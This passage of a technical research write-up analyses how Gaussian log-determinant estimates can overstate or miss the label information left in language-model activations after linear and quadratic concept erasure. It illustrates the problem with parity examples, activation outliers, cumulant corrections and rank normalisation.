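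It remains to check that no term in this average is negative. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ be the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_W^{-1/2}\Sigma_k\Sigma_W^{-1/2}$, which are the variances of class $k$ in coordinates where the pooled variance is 1. The divergence for class $k$ is then

$$\tfrac12\sum_i\big(\lambda_i-1-\log\lambda_i\big).$$

Since $\log\lambda\le\lambda-1$, with equality only at $\lambda=1$, every term is at least zero. The sum is zero only if all the eigenvalues are 1, which means $\Sigma_k=\Sigma_W$. The covariance part is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when all the class covariances are equal. In the running example the pooled variance is 2.5. The divergence is 0.158 nats for the class with variance 1 and 0.065 for the class with variance 4, and their average is 0.112.

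The proof does not require the activations to be Gaussian. It uses Gaussians with the same covariances as the activations, and the result depends only on those covariance matrices. So if the covariance part is zero and the class means are equal, a quadratic probe has no advantage, whatever the shape of the class distributions.

### What a label-free linear map can change

The data processing inequality, which Chen and Kortje apply to linear projections, implies that passing two distributions through the same map can't increase the KL divergence between them. Suppose an eraser sends every activation $x$ to $Ax+b$. This map changes the covariance of the Gaussian representing class $k$ to $A\Sigma_kA^\top$, which is the class covariance after the edit. It changes the covariance of the Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma_W$ to $A\Sigma_WA^\top$, which is the new pooled covariance. Each divergence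 in the average therefore falls or stays the same, and so does the covariance part.

The mean part can't rise either. It equals the mutual information between a Gaussian signal with covariance $\Sigma_B$ and the sum of that signal and independent Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma_W$, so the same inequality applies. If $A$ is invertible, applying its inverse can't raise the two parts, so both are unchanged. Rotating or rescaling the activations therefore doesn't change the estimate.

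LEACE can't move a concept from the means into the covariances, which was the earlier worry, because it applies the same affine map to every activation. Any covariance part that remains was there before. In the toxic-comment example, LEACE removes the whole mean part and lowers the covariance part from 0.125 to 0.063 nats. The label-using map leaves the covariance part at 0.125 nats.

The argument fails if the eraser uses a different matrix for each class, because the classes then pass through different maps. Such an eraser can give the covariance part any value, including zero. Quirke and Belrose designed QLEACE to do this, and they warn that it can add label information to the higher moments.

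The argument also fails for nonlinear maps, even label-free ones, because they don't turn the Gaussian stand-ins for the original activations into those for the mapped activations. In the running example, squaring the activations gives class means of 1 and 4 and class variances of 2 and 32, which raises the Gaussian estimate from 0.112 to 0.439 nats. The true label information stays at 0.093 nats, because squaring discards only the sign, which carries no information about the class. A higher estimate after a nonlinear eraser is therefore weak evidence that the eraser made the label easier to recover.

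### The covariance part direction by direction

For two equally common classes, the covariance part becomes a sum over directions. Whiten the activations with $\Sigma_W^{-1/2}$, which doesn't change it, and write

$$S_k=\Sigma_W^{-1/2}\Sigma_k\Sigma_W^{-1/2}$$

for the whitened class covariances. The pooled covariance is now the identity, so $S_1+S_2=2I$. Since $S_1=2I-S_2$, any eigenvector of $S_2$ is also an eigenvector of $S_1$. Along the $i$th eigenvector, class 2 has variance $1+a_i$ and class 1 has variance $1-a_i$. Both variances are positive, so $a_i$ lies strictly between $-1$ and $1$.

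The pooled term $\log\det I$ is zero. Each class has weight one half, so the covariance part is

$$-\tfrac14\sum_i\big[\log(1+a_i)+\log(1-a_i)\big]=-\tfrac14\sum_i\log\big(1-a_i^2\big).$$

In the running example the pooled variance is 2.5, so whitening turns the variances 1 and 4 into 0.4 and 1.6. This gives $a=0.6$ and a covariance part of $-\tfrac14\log 0.64=0.112$ nats, or 0.161 bits. The softer XOR pattern, in which two coordinates have correlation 0.6 in one class and $-0.6$ in the other, has two such directions, with $a=0.6$ and $a=-0.6$, so its covariance part is twice as large, 0.223 nats.

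If one class has $r$ times the variance of the other along a direction, then $a=(r-1)/(r+1)$, up to sign.

| Variance ratio | $a$ | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.112 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.277 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.810 |

For small differences the contribution is close to $a^2/4$, so halving a difference quarters its contribution. In a wide layer, small contributions can still add up to a large total. If 768 independent coordinates each have a variance 20% larger in one class, they contribute only 0.0021 nats each but 1.59 nats together. This is more than twice the entropy of a balanced binary label (0.693 nats), which is the upper limit on the true information. The estimate has no upper limit, and a single direction contributes more than 0.693 nats once the variance ratio exceeds about 62. Sampling error also tends to inflate the sum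 when the covariances are estimated from limited data.

An eraser that can delete only a limited number of directions could use this formula to choose them. *MANCE* instead deletes the two eigenvectors of the covariance difference $D=\Sigma_2-\Sigma_1$ with the largest absolute eigenvalues, and reports that deleting more did not reduce leakage further and began to harm unrelated predictions. Choosing by absolute eigenvalue favours directions in which the activations vary a lot overall. Suppose one coordinate has variances 100 and 120 in the two classes, and another, independent one has variances 1 and 9. The first has the larger difference, 20 against 8, but contributes 0.002 nats, compared with 0.255 for the second. One argument for the unwhitened criterion is that whitening magnifies errors in directions with little variance.

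The equal-means problem also arises in brain-computer interfaces, where nothing has been erased. After filtering, the electrical signal at each electrode on the scalp averages roughly zero, whether the person imagines moving the left hand or the right. The two tasks differ in how strongly the signals vary and how they vary together. Common spatial patterns, a popular method, looks for weighted sums of electrodes whose variance differs most between the tasks. It leads to the same eigenvectors. Along direction $i$, class 2 has a share $(1+a_i)/2$ of the two classes' summed variance, and the method keeps the directions where this share is closest to 0 or 1. Martín-Clemente, Olias and colleagues (2018) report in *Information Theoretic Approaches for Motor-Imagery BCI Systems* that the method began as a heuristic and was only later justified in information-theoretic terms. Samek, Kawanabe and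 Müller show in *Divergence-based Framework for Common Spatial Patterns Algorithms* that it maximises a divergence between the classes.

Chen and Kortje also look for the most informative directions when the means are equal, but they compare the two classes with each other instead of with the pooled covariance. Their divergence therefore depends on the order of the classes. In the running example, it is 0.32 nats from class 1 to class 2 and 0.81 nats in the other direction. The covariance part doesn't depend on the order because it compares both classes with the same average.

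With unequal class probabilities, the two whitened covariances still share their eigenvectors. If $s_{1i}$ and $s_{2i}$ are the class variances along direction $i$, scaled so that $p_1s_{1i}+p_2s_{2i}=1$, the covariance part is

$$-\tfrac12\sum_i\big(p_1\log s_{1i}+p_2\log s_{2i}\big).$$

The result depends on which class is rare. With variances 1 and 4, it is 0.062 nats if the wider class makes up a tenth of the data and 0.030 nats if the narrower class does, because a rare class is easier to notice when it produces unusually large values. Three or more classes generally have no common set of eigenvectors, so the determinants no longer separate into a sum over directions.

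### Singular covariances after LEACE

Anyone who applies the formula directly to LEACE's output will run into a problem. LEACE replaces each activation's discriminant score with the score's overall average, so for a binary label every erased activation $x'$ satisfies

$$\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x'-\mu)=0 .$$

The erased activations therefore lie in a hyperplane, with no variance along the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. This makes every determinant zero and every log-determinant minus infinity. With $K$ classes, up to $K-1$ directions lose their variance.

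The remedy is to compute the determinants inside the surviving subspace. Let $U$ be a matrix whose columns are an orthonormal basis of that subspace, which one can take from the eigenvectors of the erased covariance $\Sigma'$ that have nonzero eigenvalues. The Gaussian estimate after LEACE is

$$\tfrac12\log\det\big(U^\top\Sigma'U\big)-\tfrac12\sum_k p_k\log\det\big(U^\top\Sigma_k'U\big).$$

The same $U$ works for every class. LEACE applies one matrix $A$ to all classes, so if the original class covariances are invertible, each $\Sigma_k'=A\Sigma_kA^\top$ has variance in exactly the directions that $A$ can produce. The choice of basis doesn't matter, because a different basis adds the same constant to every log-determinant, and that constant cancels just as $\tfrac d2\log(2\pi e)$ did.

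In the toxic-comment example, LEACE moves all the activations onto the line $x_1+x_2=0.6$. The erased class covariances are

$$\Sigma'_{\text{toxic}}=0.125\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\Sigma'_{\text{harmless}}=0.045\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and both have determinant zero. Along the unit vector $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ the variances are 0.25 and 0.09, which gives the covariance part of 0.063 nats.

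We can also compute this estimate without running LEACE, because the scores along directions orthogonal to $\delta$ determine the erased activation. Let the columns of $V$ be an orthonormal basis for these directions. The Gaussian estimate computed on $V^\top X$, where $X$ is the original activation, equals the estimate after LEACE.

Skipping the restriction is risky because, with rounding errors, the computed lost variance is rarely exactly zero. If rounding leaves it at $10^{-8}$ in one class and $10^{-10}$ in the other, that direction alone adds 0.81 nats to the estimate, more than the entropy of a balanced binary label. Adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the diagonal of every covariance avoids this if $\varepsilon$ is much larger than the rounding error, because the lost directions then contribute $\log\varepsilon$ to every term and cancel. However, the constant also shrinks real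 differences in directions whose variance is comparable to $\varepsilon$.

A different problem arises when one class has no variance in a direction where another does. In the strict XOR pattern, for example, each class lies on its own diagonal, so both class determinants are zero while the pooled determinant is 1. No shared subspace removes this difference, and the Gaussian estimate is infinite, although the label carries only 0.693 nats. The same problem arises when a class has no more examples than the activations have dimensions, because its sample covariance is then singular whatever its true covariance is.

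## When the Gaussian estimate is wrong

### The exact error

The Gaussian estimate replaces each entropy in the label information with that of a Gaussian. To see what this costs, let $f$ be a density with covariance $\Sigma_f$, and let $g$ be the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The negentropy of $f$ is how far its entropy falls below that of $g$:

$$J(f)=\tfrac12\log\big((2\pi e)^d\det\Sigma_f\big)-h(f)=D(f\,\|\,g).$$

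The two expressions agree because $\log g$ is quadratic in $x$ and so has the same average under $f$ as under $g$. Negentropy is a KL divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when $f$ is Gaussian. Rotating or rescaling the activations doesn't change it.

Write $J(X)$ for the negentropy of all the activations together and $J_k$ for that of class $k$. Each true entropy is the Gaussian entropy minus the negentropy, so substituting into $h(X)-\sum_k p_k\,h(X\mid Z=k)$ gives

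$$I(X;Z)=I_G-J(X)+\sum_k p_kJ_k .$$

The estimate exceeds the true information by exactly $J(X)$, the negentropy of the activations as a whole, minus the average of the class negentropies $J_k$, provided the entropies and covariances are finite. If every class is Gaussian, all the $J_k$ are zero and the estimate is too high by $J(X)$. If the activations as a whole are Gaussian but the classes are not, the estimate is too low by the average $J_k$. When neither is Gaussian, the estimate can be too high or too low. For instance, squaring the activations in the running example gives each class a negentropy of 0.98 nats and the mixture 1.33 nats, so the estimate is 0.35 nats too high.

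The identity explains the error but doesn't make it easy to correct. Computing $J(X)$ exactly requires the density of the activations in hundreds of dimensions, which the Gaussian formula was meant to avoid. Some approximations need only the third and fourth moments.

### Gaussian classes and the seventh coordinate

In the running example, both classes are Gaussian, but their mixture has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian with the same variance. The mixture's negentropy, computed by numerical integration, is 0.019 nats, so the true label information is $0.112-0.019=0.093$ nats.

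This error is modest, but it grows quickly with the number of coordinates. Suppose the activation has several coordinates, each distributed as in the running example and independent of the others within each class.

| Coordinates | Gaussian estimate (nats) | True label information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.112 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 0.335 | 0.243 |
| 7 | 0.781 | 0.437 |
| 15 | 1.674 | 0.607 |

Each coordinate adds 0.112 nats to the estimate, because the log-determinants of independent coordinates add. The true information grows more slowly, because each new coordinate partly repeats the label information in the others. The estimate exceeds the label's total entropy of 0.693 nats at seven coordinates, and would be about 86 nats at 768.

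The Gaussian estimate can overstate the share of the label information that survives erasure, calculated by dividing the estimate by the label's entropy. With seven coordinates, this gives 113%, which is impossible. With three, it gives a plausible 48%, but the correct share is 35%.

For Gaussian classes the estimate is still a valid upper bound, and sometimes a fairly good one. Yi and colleagues prove that two Gaussian classes with the same covariance carry at most $p_1p_2\,\delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$ nats of label information. The Gaussian estimate for such classes is $\tfrac12\log(1+p_1p_2\,\delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta)$, which is never more than half as large. (They also state a lower bound, but it grows without limit as the class means move apart, so it can't hold in general.)

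An upper bound on label information limits the accuracy of every attacker. By Fano's inequality, for a binary label, the entropy of an attacker's error rate is at least $H(Z)-I(X;Z)$. In the running example this is at least $0.693-0.112=0.581$ nats, so no attacker can be right more than about 73% of the time. The best classifier reaches 66%. Yi and colleagues derive a related limit for any number of classes. But these limits are guaranteed only if the bound on the information is valid, and the Gaussian estimate is not a bound when the classes are not Gaussian.

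### Three-bit parity

The XOR pattern hid the label from the means but not from the covariances. With a third coordinate, it is hidden from both. Let each coordinate be $+1$ or $-1$ for the sentiment of one of three sentences, and let the label record whether the number of negative sentences is even or odd. The even class consists of four equally likely points,

$$(1,1,1),\quad(1,-1,-1),\quad(-1,1,-1),\quad(-1,-1,1),$$

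and the odd class consists of the same points with every sign reversed. In either class each coordinate is positive half the time, and any two coordinates are independent, since every combination of two signs occurs exactly once. Both class means are therefore zero, and both class covariances are the identity matrix.

Discrete points have no density, so we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 to each coordinate. Both covariances become $1.04\,I$, and both parts of the Gaussian estimate are exactly zero. Yet the sign of $x_1x_2x_3$ predicts the label with fewer than one error in a million, so the true label information is almost the full 0.693 nats.

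The missing information is all in the class negentropies. Each class has four tight clusters, and the activations as a whole have eight. The entropy of equally likely, well-separated clusters is the entropy of one cluster plus the logarithm of their number. The entropy within each class is therefore $\log 8-\log 4=\log 2$ lower than the entropy of all the activations, while the Gaussian entropies are the same. As a result, the negentropy of each class, $J_k=3.50$ nats, is 0.693 nats higher than that of the activations as a whole, $J(X)=2.81$ nats.

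LEACE leaves these activations unchanged, as would an eraser that equalises covariances, and a quadratic probe would learn nothing. The classes first differ in the third moment, where the average of $x_1x_2x_3$ is $1$ in the even class and $-1$ in the odd one. The same construction with $n$ coordinates gives classes that agree in every moment up to order $n-1$, so checking moments up to any fixed order is not sufficient.

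With only three coordinates, parity is easy for an MLP to detect. The sum $x_1+x_2+x_3$ is close to $3$ or $-1$ in the even class and close to $1$ or $-3$ in the odd class, so the MLP needs only this one direction and a few hidden units.

### What an audit can conclude

An estimate of zero is a much weaker result than perfect erasure in the sense of *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*. Linear and quadratic probes will fail, but the estimate is also zero in the parity example, where the label is almost fully exposed. An estimate of zero would certify erasure only if every class were Gaussian.

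A positive estimate that isn't just sampling error proves that some label information remains, because activations with the same distribution in every class would give an estimate of exactly zero. But the size of the estimate is not a reliable measure of how much remains. With seven coordinates like that of the running example, the estimate is nearly twice the true value. If we add the three parity coordinates to the original single coordinate, the estimate stays at 0.112 nats while the true information rises to about 0.693. Applying Fano's inequality to the estimate would still give an upper limit of 73% on an attacker's accuracy, when an attacker could be right almost always.

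The estimate can also be wrong when it is used on a quadratic eraser. Such an eraser brings the estimate to zero by design on the data used to fit it, even if label information remains in the higher moments. An eraser that uses a separate map for each class can also add label information to those moments. Checking a quadratic eraser therefore requires a different test, and a newly trained nonlinear probe is the obvious choice.

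### Outliers in language models

The size of the estimate's error depends on how far real activations are from Gaussian. The most common measure of this is excess kurtosis. For one coordinate, it is the average fourth power of the standardised values (shifted and scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1), minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and high when the coordinate has rare extreme values.

Language models produce extreme values in a few coordinates. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) measured an excess kurtosis of 81 in a Transformer with 160 million parameters. One coordinate was the largest outlier in 54% of that model's layers, and in a 290-million-parameter model the figure was 92%. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found high kurtosis throughout models with standard softmax attention, especially in the deeper layers. Average kurtosis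 was two to three times lower in models with linear attention.

The size of the outliers varies widely between models. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the layers where activations are very large, one or two principal components account for 50% to 90% of the variance. The large values matter because they are rare, so a few of them can determine a coordinate's variance. Their size alone doesn't affect the Gaussian estimate, which is the same in any units.

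Suppose a coordinate follows a standard Gaussian 99% of the time and a Gaussian with standard deviation 10 otherwise. Its excess kurtosis is 74, close to the measured 81. If only class 2 has these outliers, its variance is 1.99 while class 1 is a standard Gaussian with variance 1, and the Gaussian estimate is 0.029 nats for two equally common classes. But the coordinate helps an attacker only when an outlier appears, which is rare, so the true information is at most 0.0035 nats and the estimate is more than eight times too high.

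Outliers common to both classes have the opposite effect. Suppose that, in the running example, 1% of the values in each class come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10. The variances rise from 1 and 4 to 1.99 and 4.96, which makes the classes look more alike, and the estimate falls from 0.112 to 0.050 nats. The true information falls only from 0.093 to 0.088 nats, because 99% of the values are as informative as before.

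One could leave the worst coordinate out of the calculation. The network's predictions seem to depend little on how that coordinate varies. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) found that, in one 1.3-billion-parameter model, replacing the dominant channel with its average over tokens where it enters the token-mixing layers raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only from 15.7 to 16.9, whereas deleting it there raised perplexity to 448.7. However, an attacker who receives the full activation can still use that coordinate, so the audit would have to test it separately.

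*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that the tails matter in practice. It estimates the probability of very unlikely outputs by fitting a distribution to a model's activations. On the hardest of three kinds of text, a Gaussian fit gave estimates at least a thousand times too low for 92% of the target tokens. A heavy-tailed Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom reduced this share to about 0%. On the other two kinds of text, the choice of distribution hardly mattered. The test used a two-layer model and only 12 tokens per kind of text, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that a Gaussian can be adequate for one dataset and badly wrong for another with the same network.

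### Activations that look Gaussian

There is also evidence for the Gaussian assumption. *Expected Attention* (2025) examined the hidden states that enter the MLP layers of several language models and found that most are approximately Gaussian, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. It also cites earlier work in which values inside the attention and MLP layers look more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. If so, a Gaussian formula should suit the vectors passed between layers better than the ones inside them.

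Gaussian-looking coordinates are weak evidence that the joint distribution is Gaussian. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, densely mixing $d$ coordinates shrinks excess kurtosis by a factor of order $1/d$. A rotation can do this kind of mixing without changing negentropy, so the coordinates can look almost Gaussian afterwards even though the activations as a whole are as far from Gaussian as before.

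In a variant of the parity example, the activation has three independent standard Gaussian coordinates and the label is the sign of their product. The activations are exactly Gaussian when both classes are pooled. Within each class, every coordinate is also exactly Gaussian and every pair of coordinates is independent, so histograms and two-coordinate scatter plots look the same for both classes. The Gaussian estimate is zero, even though the activation completely determines the label.

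The published kurtosis figures also pool all inputs, but the identity uses both the pooled negentropy $J(X)$ and the negentropy $J_k$ of each class. If a non-Gaussian coordinate is independent of the others and has the same distribution in every class, it adds the same amount to $J(X)$ and to every $J_k$, so its contributions cancel. High kurtosis is therefore a reason to distrust the estimate, but it does not show how large the error is.

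### Clusters

The Gaussian estimate fails on parity because the classes occupy different clusters but have the same mean and covariance. Real activations also seem to form clusters. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fitted mixtures of 1,000 to 32,000 Gaussians to 100 million activations from each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each Gaussian had its own centre and ten main directions of variation. Some covered a narrow pattern, such as the word "National" in different contexts, while others covered a broad theme, such as film genres.

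A flexible mixture can fit almost any smooth distribution, so a good fit with thousands of components wouldn't by itself prove that the clusters are real. Better evidence is that the components have recognisable meanings and that neighbouring ones are often related. Of 670 components that Shafran and colleagues checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. A concept such as emotion was typically spread over several nearby Gaussians.

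If toxic and harmless comments fall into different sets of clusters, equalising the class means and covariances won't generally merge those sets, so an MLP can still learn which regions belong to which class. The covariances are very unlikely to match exactly in unedited activations, as they do in the parity example, but a quadratic eraser is designed to make them match. Shafran and colleagues found their clusters in activations from general text, though, and nobody has shown how much label information those clusters would carry after such an edit.

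### Gaussian probes on word representations

*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) provides more direct evidence. The researchers modelled each class as a Gaussian and checked how well this predicted labels for grammatical properties, such as tense and number, in 36 languages. They used representations from BERT and from fastText, an older word-embedding method. They added coordinates one at a time and estimated the label information from the predictions on new words.

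Adding a coordinate can't reduce the true label information, but the researchers' estimates often began to fall after a certain number of coordinates. They attribute this to coordinates that don't fit the Gaussian assumption, though they also name overfitting as a possible cause. They found one clear case by fitting a heavier-tailed model, which favoured two fastText coordinates that were informative about whether a Portuguese word was singular or plural but were visibly not Gaussian. The Gaussian probe had not favoured this pair.

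*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) later compared its own linear probe with a Gaussian probe on 29 combinations of language and property. The linear probe, which makes no assumption about the shape of the classes, generally recovered more label information from BERT, even though the Gaussian probe can use covariance differences that a linear one can't. This may be partly because a Gaussian probe has to estimate a whole covariance matrix for every class, while a linear probe needs only a single weight per coordinate and class. We therefore can't tell from this result how much of the Gaussian probe's shortfall came from non-Gaussian classes and how much from too little data.

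## Higher moments, rank normalisation and Gaussian classifiers

### Correcting for skewness and kurtosis

The Gaussian estimate exceeds the true label information by $J(X)-\sum_k p_kJ_k$, so anyone who could estimate these negentropies could correct it. The usual shortcut uses cumulants, which are combinations of moments. For a single coordinate $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1, the third cumulant is the skewness, $\kappa_3=\mathbb E[x^3]$, and the fourth is the excess kurtosis, $\kappa_4=\mathbb E[x^4]-3$. Both are zero for a Gaussian. The approximation is

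$$J\approx\frac{\kappa_3^2}{12}+\frac{\kappa_4^2}{48}.$$

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook, credits it to Comon and likens the underlying expansion to a Taylor expansion around a Gaussian. Write the density of $x$ as the standard Gaussian density times $1+h(x)$, with

$$h(x)=\frac{\kappa_3}{6}(x^3-3x)+\frac{\kappa_4}{24}(x^4-6x^2+3)+\dots$$

The negentropy is the Gaussian average of $(1+h)\log(1+h)$, which is roughly $h+h^2/2$ when $h$ is small. Under the Gaussian, the two polynomials have mean zero, are uncorrelated, and have mean squares of 6 and 24, so the average of $h$ is zero and the average of $h^2/2$ is the formula above.

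The correction to $I_G$ subtracts the approximate negentropy of the pooled activations and adds the weighted average of the approximate negentropies of the classes. The activations are standardised first, using each class's own mean and variance for the class terms. In the running example both classes are Gaussian, so their negentropies are zero and only the pooled term remains. The mixture has $\kappa_4=1.08$, which gives an approximate negentropy of 0.024 nats, against a true value of 0.019. The corrected estimate is 0.087 nats, closer to the true 0.093 than the original 0.112.

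Adding more terms can make the estimate worse. *Cumulant Expansion of Mutual Information for Quantifying Leakage of a Protected Secret* (Rioul, Cheng and Guilley, 2021) derives the next terms, which for a symmetric distribution are $-\kappa_4^3/48+\kappa_6^2/1440$. In the running example $\kappa_6$ is zero and the other term is $-0.026$, so the longer formula gives a negentropy of $-0.002$ nats, which is impossible. The corrected estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, however many terms it includes, and it becomes reliable only as the cumulants approach zero.

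For small cumulants, though, the expansion can show what a quadratic eraser would leave. Rioul and colleagues study attackers who try to recover a secret key from a chip's power consumption. Designers protect the chip by making the mean, the variance and sometimes further moments of the measurement the same for every value of the secret. If the classes first differ in the third moment, the leading term of the information per standardised coordinate is

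$$\frac{1}{12}\sum_k p_k\,(\kappa_{3,k}-\kappa_3)^2,$$

where $\kappa_{3,k}$ is the skewness of class $k$ and $\kappa_3$ that of the pooled data. Two equally common classes with skewness $0.5$ and $-0.5$ would carry about 0.02 nats.

For vectors, the formula sums squared cumulants over all triples and quadruples of whitened coordinates. This captures some of the information that $I_G$ misses. For three-bit parity with a little noise, the correction raises the estimate from zero to 0.44 nats, while the true value is 0.69. For five-bit parity it would add nothing, because the classes have the same moments up to fourth order.

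### Heavy tails and 76 million moments

Outliers in language-model activations break the assumption that $h$ is small. For the earlier coordinate with 1% outliers, the excess kurtosis of 74 gives an approximate negentropy of 113 nats, while numerical integration gives 0.28. The approximation is too large because it squares the kurtosis. The outliers can raise the true negentropy to at most 0.34 nats, which is half the logarithm of the factor by which they inflate the variance. If only class 2 has the outliers, the correction changes the estimate from 0.029 to about $-33$ nats, although the true value is at most 0.0035.

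Kurtosis is also hard to estimate from a sample, because a few extreme values can dominate a fourth power. *Independent vector analysis* (2025), an introduction for statisticians, describes Hyvärinen's more robust alternative, which averages a function that grows more slowly, such as $\log\cosh x$. The approximate negentropy is then proportional to the squared difference between this average and its value for a Gaussian. Outliers affect this estimate much less, but it depends on the chosen function and still isn't a bound.

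Wide layers are harder to handle because an activation with 768 coordinates has 75,792,640 distinct third moments and about 14.6 billion distinct fourth moments. With $n$ examples of Gaussian data, sampling noise in each third moment adds $1/(2n)$ nats on average to the approximate negentropy. The class figures contain more noise than the pooled figure because they come from fewer examples. With two equally common classes and 7,200 examples in total, as in *MANCE*, noise in the third moments alone would raise the corrected estimate by more than 5,000 nats.

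Using only the skewness and kurtosis of each of the 768 coordinates would avoid most of this noise, but it would ignore every moment that involves several coordinates, including the one that reveals the label in the parity example. Reducing the activations to a few directions first therefore makes the correction more practical.

### Rank normalisation

Instead of estimating $J(X)$, one can try to make it zero. This is the idea behind Gaussian copula mutual information, which Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2016), in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*, developed to measure how brain recordings depend on a stimulus. (A copula describes how variables depend on one another, separately from the distribution of each one.) For activations and a label, the procedure is:

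1. Rank the $n$ values of each coordinate, with all classes pooled, and divide the ranks by $n+1$.
2. Replace each result with the standard Gaussian quantile at that level, so that the median becomes 0 and the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96.
3. Compute $I_G$ on the transformed activations.

The first two steps apply an increasing, and therefore invertible, map to each coordinate, except where values are tied, so ties aside they don't change the true label information. They do limit the influence of outliers, because the largest of 10,000 values becomes 3.72 however extreme it was.

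With one coordinate, the result is a lower bound. The pooled values are Gaussian after the transformation, so $J(X)=0$ and the negentropy identity becomes

$$I(X;Z)=I_G+\sum_k p_kJ_k\ \ge\ I_G .$$

The estimate falls short of the true label information by the average class negentropy. In the running example, the transformation changes the class variances from 1 and 4 to 0.48 and 1.52, and the estimate becomes 0.079 nats, below the true 0.093. Ince and colleagues value having a lower bound because they use the estimate as a test statistic, comparing it with values computed after shuffling the labels.

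The bound can be very loose. For two continuous variables, Ince and colleagues give the example $y=|x|$ plus noise, where the estimate is zero although the true information can be arbitrarily large. The version for labels computes a separate variance for each class, so it detects unequal spread, as in the running example. It still cannot distinguish classes whose means and variances are equal after the transformation.

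### Why the bound fails for several coordinates

Ince and colleagues say their method for labels suits a continuous variable with one or more coordinates. They argue that rank normalisation makes the pooled distribution Gaussian by design, so the estimate is a lower bound. This is correct for one coordinate. With several, it makes each coordinate Gaussian but not necessarily the vector. $J(X)$ can then be positive, and if it is larger than the average class negentropy, the estimate is too high.

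This happens with independent copies of the running example. The transformed coordinates are still independent within each class, so each adds 0.079 nats. The table compares the result with $I_G$ and with the cumulant correction, which here uses the distribution's exact moments.

| Coordinates | Gaussian estimate | With cumulant correction | After rank normalisation | True label information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
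| 1 | 0.112 | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 0.335 | 0.213 | 0.237 | 0.243 |
| 7 | 0.781 | 0.271 | 0.553 | 0.437 |
| 15 | 1.674 | −0.392 | 1.184 | 0.607 |

At seven coordinates, the supposed lower bound is already above the true value. At nine it would exceed the label's entropy.

Ince and colleagues cite *An information theoretic approach to statistical dependence* (2009) for the bound, which that paper states for two scalar variables. After the method makes both variables Gaussian, a given correlation between them implies a minimum amount of mutual information. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (2010) shows that a covariance matrix alone implies no such minimum, because the minimum also depends on the distribution of each variable. This is a good reason to rank the values first, but it doesn't show that the bound holds for a label and a vector.

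Rank normalisation also makes the estimate depend on the choice of axes. In the strict XOR pattern, the two coordinates have the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other. With a little noise added, the estimate is 0.26 nats in the original coordinates and 0.66 after a 45-degree rotation, although the true information is 0.69 in both cases. The ordinary $I_G$ doesn't change under rotation. Because rank normalisation is nonlinear, it can also create a difference between class means that LEACE had equalised. A positive mean part after ranking therefore doesn't show that LEACE failed.

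Reducing the activation to a single score first can restore the guarantee. For very high-dimensional recordings, Ince and colleagues suggest training a decoder, such as a linear discriminant, and applying their estimator to its output on new data. After mean matching, a linear discriminant could barely separate the classes, but a quadratic probe or an MLP could supply the score for a binary label. The score can't contain more label information than the activation, so apart from sampling error, the estimate is also a lower bound for the activation.

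Another option is to make the whole vector Gaussian. In *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025) use an invertible neural network to make each of two continuous vectors Gaussian, then model the dependence between them with a mixture of Gaussian copulas. They describe the first step as a generalisation of ordinary ranking. If an auditor applied such a map to the pooled activations, $J(X)$ would be zero and $I_G$ on the result would again be a lower bound. With an imperfect map, $I_G$ could exceed the true value by at most the remaining $J(X)$. But the auditor would have to learn a distribution in hundreds of dimensions, and the bound might still be useless. It would be zero in the earlier variant of the parity example, where the pooled activations are already Gaussian.

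### Scoring a Gaussian classifier

There is a safer way to use the class means and covariances. Fit a Gaussian density $g_k$ to the training activations of each class, and use Bayes' rule to predict the label of a new activation:

$$q(k\mid x)=\frac{p_k\,g_k(x)}{\sum_j p_j\,g_j(x)} .$$

This is quadratic discriminant analysis, the quadratic classifier described earlier with estimated means and covariances. The estimate of the label information is $H(Z)$ minus the classifier's cross-entropy on held-out data.

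Like any probe's score, this is a lower bound on the true label information in expectation, even if the classes aren't Gaussian or the covariances are inaccurate. It also can't exceed $H(Z)$, since cross-entropy is never negative. If the classes are Gaussian and the fit is perfect, it equals the true label information. In the table above, a Gaussian classifier with the correct parameters would reproduce the last column.

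The same Gaussians give much larger numbers in $I_G$, and writing the two estimates side by side shows why. Let $m(x)=\sum_j p_jg_j(x)$ be the mixture of the class Gaussians and $g(x)$ the single Gaussian with the total mean and covariance. If the Gaussians have the correct means and covariances, then

$$H(Z)-\text{cross-entropy}=\sum_k p_k\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\frac{g_k(X)}{m(X)}\,\Big|\,Z=k\Big],$$

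$$I_G=\sum_k p_k\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\frac{g_k(X)}{g(X)}\,\Big|\,Z=k\Big].$$

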